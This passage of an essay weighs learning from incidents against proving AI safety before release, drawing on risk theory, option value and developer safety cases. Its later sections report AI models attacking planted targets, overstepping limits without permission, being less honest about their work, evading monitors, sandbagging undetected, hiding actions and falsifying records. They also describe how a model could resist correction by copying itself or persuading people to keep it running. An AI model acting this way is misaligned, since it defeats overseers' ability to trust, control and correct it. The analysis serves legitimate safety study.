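Two copies of an AI model have the same training and weights, so there is less reason to expect independent errors from them than from Knight and Leveson's programs. Even a separately built monitor needs testing with the particular system it monitors. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini make this point about self-driving cars, where a safety monitor's effectiveness depends on the car's other software.

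Finally, people start using AI for new things. If agents could move money in only 10 million of the billion clean sessions, the limit for that use is three disasters per 10 million sessions, a hundred times higher than the limit for the whole record. A company that then sells the agent to banks should use the higher limit. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. This works only for situations that someone has thought to separate. It also cannot account fully for attackers, who look for inputs on which a model fails instead of choosing them at random.

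### Do small incidents predict disasters?

Since disasters are rare, safety managers often count smaller incidents instead. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People later drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many managers concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious ones in proportion.

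The safety consultant Fred Manuele objected that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the records behind them are missing. He also argued that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is an example. It happened after a tower overfilled with fuel, which preventing slips and falls does little to stop. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

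Some evidence supports Heinrich. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and reported in 2018 that sites with a higher number of less serious injuries were more likely to have a death later. A badly run mine probably has more accidents of every kind. Minor injuries are therefore a useful warning about management, but the finding does not establish a fixed ratio or show that preventing minor injuries prevents deaths.

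Counting near misses does not lower the rule of three's upper limit on expected disasters either. Suppose a developer records 300 near misses and no disasters in a year. The rule puts the upper limit on the share of near misses that become disasters at 1%. If the developer expects another 300 near misses next year, the upper limit is three disasters, the same as if it had not counted near misses at all. California alleges about 80 losses of control at OpenAI. If none led to catastrophe, the upper limit on the chance that the next one will is just under 4%, assuming the incidents were independent.

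A count of near misses is more useful when engineers understand how a near miss turns into a disaster. Near Reagan airport, it was clear how a close approach between an aeroplane and a helicopter could become a collision, so reducing the number of close approaches would have reduced the risk of a collision. Similarly, a developer has good reason to treat an agent's escape from a sandbox as a precursor of a more damaging escape. A fall in the number of rude answers provides no evidence about the risk of such an escape.

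Even a relevant count can mislead. Companies testing self-driving cars record "disengagements", occasions when a human driver takes over, and these often become rarer as testing continues. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues against extrapolating that trend to support a safety claim. The number could fall because the software has improved, or because drivers have come to trust it and intervene later.

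Combining different kinds of failure in one total causes a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor in a self-driving car that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, twice braking unnecessarily and twice failing to brake. If the log records only the total number of failures, an assessor cannot tell how many were the dangerous kind. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may be far too optimistic.

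## When is learning by trial and error ruled out?

Someone has to survive an incident to learn from it, so the case for learning from incidents depends on how bad a failure can be as well as how often it happens. Scholars argued about this for decades before AI developers did, mostly in relation to nuclear power, wild land and the climate.

### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In a letter dated four days later, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that people who must know how something will turn out before they do it cannot do anything new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers remove the faults as they gain experience.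 With fewer trials, they find and fix fewer faults.

Precaution also uses up resources. To prove that no harm will occur, a developer has to rule out one imagined danger after another, and people can always imagine more. Wildavsky thought precaution made disasters less likely but worse when they came, because society had already used up the resources it needed to respond.

Aaron Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts anticipation, or predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, or coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, explains that resilience depends on general resources such as knowledge, wealth and organisational capacity, which people can apply to problems they did not foresee.

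One of his examples, quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, compares two earthquakes. One in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands. He attributes the difference to wealth, but Los Angeles had spent some of its wealth on anticipation, in the form of buildings designed to withstand earthquakes.

Wildavsky also held that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks. Some firms fail, and the others learn from them. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, stresses his related point that backups work only if they fail independently. Forty hospitals trying forty different purchasing agents could learn from the one that caused a shortage, but copies of the same agent would probably all fail together.

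### When Wildavsky allows anticipation

According to Short, Wildavsky prefers anticipation to resilience only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If only one of these conditions holds, he still favors more resilience than anticipation, because a badly aimed precaution can do more harm than good.

He put the exception differently in the 1979 letter, where he said he would guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they came. He would also have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine a world so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They say that people in such a world would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

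These tests conflict over the hazards that matter most in the AI dispute, namely possible disasters that nobody can describe in advance and from which nobody could recover. The test based on knowledge favours resilience because people cannot predict the danger, while the test based on recovery favours anticipation. Wildavsky's principles therefore do not settle what to do about such hazards.

Short also disputes Wildavsky's argument that, since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that scientists discovered many of these hazards instead of introducing them, and that governments did much of the monitoring that made people healthier. He also thinks Wildavsky neglects fairness, because the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who chose to run the trial. Finally, he warns that damage to the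 biosphere may be approaching a threshold beyond which it cannot recover, so a good record up to that point would offer little reassurance.

### Bostrom's argument that nobody would be left to learn

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He distinguishes these risks from disasters that humanity could endure. Even a world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable in his sense, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

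Nick Bostrom argues that with existential risks, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People cannot wait to see what happens and then limit the damage. They have to foresee new kinds of threat and pay to prevent them, without the kind of experience that taught earlier generations to handle fires and epidemics.

People cannot learn from a disaster that kills everyone, but they might still learn from smaller failures beforehand. Nor does it follow that any particular technology carries such a risk. Bostrom's list of ways the world might end includes "something unforeseen", because he thinks it foolish to be confident that people have thought of everything. His approach depends on foresight, so it has the same difficulty as a safety case with hazards that nobody has listed.

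Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some of its builders worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They could not find out by trying, but the physics was good enough for them to calculate that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. AI researchers have no comparably strong theory for calculating what a more capable model cannot do.

A critic writing for IEET, a transhumanist think tank, complains that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat and never as an opportunity. He also thinks a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. If he is right, there would usually be survivors who could learn from the disaster, but few people would accept that as a reason to risk one.

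### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a more precise way to decide when to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working separately that year, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A landowner who waits can still build next year, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If the landowner might learn something useful in the meantime, waiting has an extra value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

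Suppose an AI developer has to choose between publishing a model's weights now and keeping the model on its own servers for a year. Publishing would bring the public an extra £10 million of benefit each year. There is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous ability. If it does, published weights would bring no benefit in the second year and would cause £60 million of harm. A year of study would reveal whether the model has the ability. The figures below are in millions of pounds, compared with never publishing.

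| | Year 1 | Year 2 if safe (80%) | Year 2 if dangerous (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −60 | 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 8 + 0 = 8 |

Publishing now is worth 6, but waiting is worth 8, because the developer can then publish if the model proves safe and hold it back if it does not. A developer that waited but learned nothing new would do best never to publish, which is worth 0. The information is therefore worth 8, more than the 6 the developer gives up by not publishing at once. The calculation uses only averages, so the result does not depend on the developer being cautious by temperament.

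Delay does not always pay. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Publish now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of danger is 10% | 13 | 9 | Publish |
| A year of waiting teaches nothing | 6 | 0 | Publish |
| Study finds the dangerous ability only half the time | 6 | 2 | Publish |
| The developer could withdraw the weights after a year | 18 | 8 | Publish |
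| The harm would be £600 million | −102 | 8 | Wait |

With the original harm of £60 million, waiting is the better choice only if the study detects a dangerous ability at least five times in six. If the harm is £600 million and the study detects the danger only half the time, the developer should not publish even after a reassuring result. Greater possible harm therefore strengthens the case for waiting, but it also means the developer needs stronger evidence before publishing.

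Economists still debate how general the result is. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty favours keeping options open in more cases than people had recognised, but that this can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the idea to similar work on when companies should postpone investments they cannot reverse.

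Wildavsky's argument applies when people can learn about a hazard only by using the technology. If they pause, they lose the benefits and learn nothing. But he also said that people should sample the unknown "in small doses". A developer that hosts a model for a few thousand users is doing that, because it can stop, whereas one that publishes the weights accepts the full risk at once and can't withdraw them. Option value therefore supports reversible trials more strongly than no trials.

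The example also leaves out other companies. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, one developer can't preserve the option for the public by holding back. Delaying release by a year can itself cause irreversible harm, for instance to patients the model would have helped.

### Sunstein on catastrophic harm

The strongest versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until someone shows that it is harmless. Wildavsky and Wildavsky object even to the milder version that San Francisco adopted in 2003, under which the city may not postpone protective measures merely because the science is uncertain. In their view, this version assumes that the measures themselves don't harm health. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, also argues that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because both acting and refusing to act carry risks.

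*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) makes a narrower proposal: when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a harm could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. One of Sunstein's reasons is that politicians tend to put off spending if the benefit would come long after they leave office.

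Where regulators cannot estimate probabilities at all, Sunstein sometimes accepts maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi showed that this rule can require strange choices. A New Yorker offered a dull job at home and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull one, because the flight to Chicago might crash. Sunstein therefore limits maximin to cases where the worst outcome is much worse than the alternatives and avoiding it does not cost too much.

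Every death is irreversible, so regulators have to judge how much harm triggers the first rule. Maximin also applies only under a degree of ignorance that may be rare. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* argues that people can usually put a rough number on a danger, and that this is harder for AI but not impossible. With AI, people also disagree about which choice has the worst outcome. Someone who expects an AI system to prevent the next great pandemic can imagine a terrible result from holding it back.

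### Weitzman on extreme tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that very unlikely disasters can dominate a decision even when people weigh them by their probability. Whether they do depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its size grows.

Suppose accidents killing about 1,000 people happen once a century, an average of ten deaths a year. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident twenty times rarer, accidents killing 10,000 add only five deaths a year, and larger ones add less and less. A regulator can then concentrate on the smaller accidents, which are also the ones that give it experience. But if each tenfold increase makes an accident only five times rarer, accidents killing 10,000 add twenty deaths a year, those killing 100,000 add forty, and so on. If the largest possible accident kills a billion people, accidents of that size account for about half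 of all expected deaths, although they would happen only once in about 1.6 million years. A regulator would then learn almost nothing from small accidents about where most of the danger lay.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman showed that uncertainty about how the climate works can produce a "fat" tail of this sort. He combined this with the common assumption that the value of extra money rises without limit as people get poorer. In his model, society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount to reduce the risk, a result he called the dismal theorem. He thought the result showed how much an ordinary cost-benefit analysis depends on its assumptions about the worst outcomes, not that anyone should spend without limit.

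William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently fat and the value of money rises without limit as people approach ruin. People accept small risks of death for modest benefits, so they do not behave as if the second condition were true. The same reasoning would also require unlimited spending against every other remote threat to civilisation, including asteroids, which is impossible.

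Part of Weitzman's work withstands this criticism and applies to AI. Someone who wants to learn from small incidents has to assume that large incidents are much rarer than small ones or resemble them. Nobody has enough data to know how fat the tail is for AI, and the rule of three shows that a record without disasters cannot settle the question. But without that data, nobody can derive a particular probability of catastrophe from a fat-tailed model either.

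### Is there only one attempt with AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply Bostrom's argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that researchers can study AI systems for years while those systems are too weak to overpower anyone, but that someone will eventually run one that is strong enough. The methods for controlling it then have to work the first time, in conditions that no earlier test reproduced. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach for repairs once it has left.

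People who think trial and error is ruled out for strong AI systems accept that researchers will have practice with weaker ones, but doubt that it will carry over. They argue that a weak model's good behavior when it has no chance of taking control is little evidence of how a strong model would behave when it does have the chance.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but disagreed that researchers cannot learn from experiments and failures before it. This distinction matters because the first half of the argument is close to a definition, and the practical conclusion depends almost entirely on the second.

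OpenAI made learning from weaker systems part of its strategy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that releasing less powerful systems first would give society time to adapt and reduce the number of situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. Learning this way works only if a dangerous kind of failure first appears in a mild form, and somebody recognises and corrects it before much more powerful systems arrive.

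The last of these conditions depends on how quickly failures can be corrected compared with how quickly models become more capable. Suppose a new generation of models comes out every six months, and each could do three times as much damage as the one before if it failed in a certain way. If correcting that failure takes a year, the potential damage will have grown ninefold by the time the correction is ready. If each generation could do ten times as much damage as the one before, the potential damage will have grown a hundredfold.

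The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. It was a warning that did limited damage, as advocates of the gradual approach expect, but it came after OpenAI had failed to act on milder warnings.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single critical attempt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. People can limit that power with ordinary methods, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it and keeping a way to switch it off.

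Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience. They would put many defences outside the model, for example in email filters that catch fraud whoever wrote it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because if society relied on a few models, a single flaw could cause harm in many places at once. They also want policymakers to collect better evidence about AI's risks and choose measures that would be useful whether or not the most alarming forecasts are right.

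Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that need an organisation's cooperation, such as those that could follow if a hospital let an agent order medicines without a pharmacist. It is weaker where a system can gain access that nobody meant to give it, as happened when agents entered Hugging Face, which had not adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better security is one of the defences they recommend, and that answer works as long as defenders can improve faster than the systems they are defending against.

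### Sorting AI hazards by reversibility

People who argue about whether AI permits trial and error often have different failures in mind.

| Hazard | What people can still do afterwards | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a hosted model | Withdraw the model or restore the previous version | Harm to users in the meantime |
| A dangerous ability in published weights | Strengthen other defences and publish a safer successor | The copies other people already have |
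| Help with making a pathogen | Block similar requests, contain the outbreak and develop vaccines | The deaths and the attacker's knowledge |
| Loss of control over a model | Shut the model down, if that is still possible | In the worst case, the loss of the ability to correct anything |

Learning by trial and error is easiest with a hosted model, because its developer can withdraw it. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But withdrawing a model becomes harder as people come to depend on it. If the forty hospitals had dismissed their purchasing staff, switching off the agents could itself cause shortages.

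Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so waiting has option value. The developer can usually learn a good deal from a hosted version first.

Withdrawing an AI model cannot reverse the harm from a pathogen it helped create. A company could withdraw a hosted model an hour after it helped an attacker, but the attacker would still have the instructions. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work, and he doubts that anyone could have contained the information. Society can still learn from an outbreak. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but by the end of 2020 countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths. Most outbreaks would be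 endurable in Bostrom's sense, but a deliberate one would still not be an acceptable experiment.

Unlike the other hazards in the table, an extreme loss of control might leave people unable to act on what they have learned, because the system could prevent its own correction. The July breach was less extreme, since OpenAI could still shut down the models involved. A more capable system might copy itself onto computers its developer does not control, or persuade people to keep it running. Nobody has shown that current models could prevent their own correction, and researchers disagree about whether future ones will.

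### What each side must show

Those who favor learning from incidents after release have to give a reason to expect that the first serious failure will do limited harm. For a hosted assistant that gives bad advice, they can argue that the developer can withdraw it quickly. For a model that might help somebody make a pathogen, they need an argument about the most harm one successful misuse could do, because a rapid response protects only the people it reaches in time. They also have to show that milder failures would come first and that the developer would act on them, which requires evidence about the developer as well as the model.

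People who want proof of safety before release need evidence that the system, or one the developer might soon build from it, could plausibly cause a catastrophe from which nobody recovers; describing the catastrophe is not enough. They also have to explain what people would learn during the delay. A delay has a clear purpose if research on hosted or weaker models would reveal the danger. But if only full use would reveal it, waiting a year does not help, and they are in effect arguing for a ban until the science improves. They would then have to justify the ban's drawbacks and explain how it would bind less careful developers.

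## Can safety be demonstrated before release today?

Even if everyone agreed that developers should prove a model is safe before release, developers would still need a way to prove it. They currently argue either that the model cannot do the harmful thing (an inability argument) or that safeguards make the harm unlikely (a safeguards argument). Goemans, Clymer and their colleagues worked through both forms of argument.

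The inability argument requires fewer assumptions, because the developer doesn't have to predict how attackers will behave or whether a filter will stop them. By September 2026, however, OpenAI could no longer make this argument about cybersecurity, and Anthropic could still make it about novel biological and chemical weapons but not known ones.

### OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that threshold.

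OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

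OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI could no longer claim that the model was incapable of serious attacks, so it relied on safeguards to prevent people from misusing Astra and to prevent Astra from attacking something on its own initiative.

To limit misuse, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity features, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. About one in twelve of these requests still got through, so OpenAI adds filters outside the model and watches accounts it considers risky.

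Automated monitors read Astra's reasoning and stop tasks that look suspicious, to limit unauthorised actions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

OpenAI concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its announcement gives no probability for that harm, so readers can't compare it with the figure of one in ten million per year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. OpenAI may have a fuller argument internally. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties, the company promises a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail.

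Outside reviewers have found one reason to doubt arguments of this kind. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

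### Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds

Anthropic uses both forms of argument for the same model. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The company therefore relies on safeguards for known weapons, including the expanded biological protections it had applied to two earlier models, and argues that the model isn't capable enough to cross the threshold for novel ones.

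That second argument relies on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic thought kept the earlier model below CB-2. Those weaknesses limit how far either model can replace scarce human experts. Reusing the earlier work is sensible, but any mistake in the judgment about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5.

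Anthropic had already found such judgments difficult in June. A copy of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, titled *Claude Fable 5*, calls the decision that the model was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The wording of the threshold affects whether such a model crosses it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic's earlier description focused on models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it appears to make an inability argument easier, because a model could help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace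 the best of them.

Tests also can't distinguish between models that do very well on them. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model reached the top of many concrete tests. Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low therefore depended partly on judgment. Its 2026 policy accordingly gives less weight to whether a model has crossed a threshold and more to an overall assessment of risk.

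### Human studies are slower than releases

Developers can learn more by watching people try to do the work with a model's help. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5.1, points out how much that judgment depended on such studies. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

Hong and co-authors published a randomised trial in February 2026 that shows that such studies are valuable but soon go out of date. In mid-2025 they gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks resembling the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use the internet and the AI models available at the time, while the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI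 group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks.

This trial is better evidence about novices than a model's score on biology questions, because a person can have good instructions and still fail in the lab. But only about nine people completed the core tasks, too few to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The trial also tested novices, whereas CB-2 concerns expert teams developing new weapons.

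The models had changed by the time the results appeared. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between June and September. If a study finds that an old model gives dangerous help, a more capable successor probably does too, unless its developer has added safeguards. But the successor may also give dangerous help that the old model didn't, so slow studies are more useful for showing that new models are dangerous than for showing that they are safe.

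### Models that recognise tests

A safeguards argument usually assumes that the model will behave in use as it did in testing. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI designed a test to see whether a model would attack the systems around its task when the task was too hard. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked them.

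That is a large improvement, but Astra may have known it was being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, points out that the model reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no attacks. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that the attack rate is below about 0.3%. But suppose the model recognises some tests and always behaves well in those. If it recognises half, only the other 500 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the limit rises to about 0.6%. If it recognises 99%, only ten informative tests remain, and the limit rises to about 26%.

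Nobody knows which of these figures is closest for Astra. A model that thinks about grading might behave just as well without such thoughts, and OpenAI distinguishes having them from acting on them in a way that undermines the test. Developers also can't just discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic concedes that this earlier model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

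More realistic tests are a partial solution. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, which presumably look less like tests than a planted target does. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. In another test, built after Astra's training had finished, Astra ignored warnings such as "access denied" in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. These were mostly low-stakes situations, and OpenAI ran the test without its outer safeguards. The results suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol, but they don't establish that it behaves well enough, which a safety case has to show.

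OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September, six days after the release, to stress that seeing no failures in a test does not establish reliability elsewhere. It had already learned this from use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, partly because steps that looked acceptable one by one could add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

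### Less informative reasoning

Developers also look for signs of misbehavior in a model's chain of thought, but Astra's is less useful for this than Sol's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

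This weakens both forms of argument. A monitor that can miss sabotage is a less reliable safeguard, and a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can fail deliberately without being detected. Low scores were already limited evidence, and OpenAI's governance framework treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The researchers had instructed Astra to evade them, and they found no sign of secret messages in its reasoning, so these findings do not show that it hides its intentions in ordinary use. Still, a developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning can't assume that the method will work on the next model.

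### A published safety argument

Anthropic has published something close to a full safety case. The misalignment argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) consists of numbered claims that critics can dispute separately. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The claim about misalignment is based partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, so it depends on how closely new models resemble them.

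The seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient". The hospital assessors assumed much the same thing, that their list was complete, but didn't state it. Stating the assumption lets reviewers challenge it. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic repeats its overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". Outsiders can examine its reasons, but they cannot tell from the word "low" how much risk the company is accepting on everyone else's behalf.

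### What the companies promise

Under its governance framework, OpenAI decides how much remaining risk is acceptable and will not release a model that exceeds this level until it has added enough safeguards. For harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Its framework for demonstrating safety therefore also relies partly on learning from use.

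Competition can weaken these promises. AI News quotes a clause in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, which is a reason for such exceptions. But a developer that goes ahead because of a rival's conduct has not shown that its own model is safe.

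Google DeepMind promises a safety case review before the public launch of any model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that might greatly speed up AI research. Feakins and colleagues note that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted safety cases, but they would want work on the safety case to start earlier.

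The safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September starts earlier, during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the company's guidelines cover how models are trained, the systems that contain them and how their actions are monitored. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set limits that block further work. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, a useful precaution after agents falsified some records in July.

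*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a rule intended to counter confirmation bias. Someone must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety argument, and the training team must respond to it. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, which could have shortened the incident of 20 September.

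These procedures are better than a sign-off at the end of a PowerPoint session, but OpenAI was still implementing them when it published them. They don't cover internal use or public release, and the people with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model.

On 1 December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that every company should have to show adequate safeguards when its models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold. Common rules would spare careful companies a competitive disadvantage, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce them. It suggested setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published, because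 they come from its internal code.

### The model OpenAI held back

Tests can stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

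This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can affect what it sells. The decision was easier than some future ones will be, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers could keep using it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. The choice would be harder if a model were popular with early customers but its safety argument had a gap.

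OpenAI hopes to train new versions from the same base model. That is reasonable, but repeated attempts make a passing result less convincing. Suppose an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing the tests by luck. If a developer produces five unsafe versions and their results are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass. Training against the faults found in testing can make a pass even less convincing, because the model may learn to avoid those faults only in situations that resemble the tests. The developer therefore needs to write new tests for each version after its training has finished, as OpenAI did for parts of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

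## How does drug regulation combine approval with later surveillance?

Since 1938, American companies have had to give the government evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that evidence, then monitors the drug for as long as it is on sale, because even a large trial involves too few people to reveal every harm.

### From the laboratory to approval

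A company starts with laboratory and animal studies. Before testing the drug on people, it must send the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to respond and can put the trial on hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk.

The FDA's *Step 3* describes the three phases of trials that follow. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months to learn what dose the body tolerates. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it for as long as two years, which gives early evidence of benefit and more information about side effects. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase 3. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs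 that enter human trials pass all three phases.

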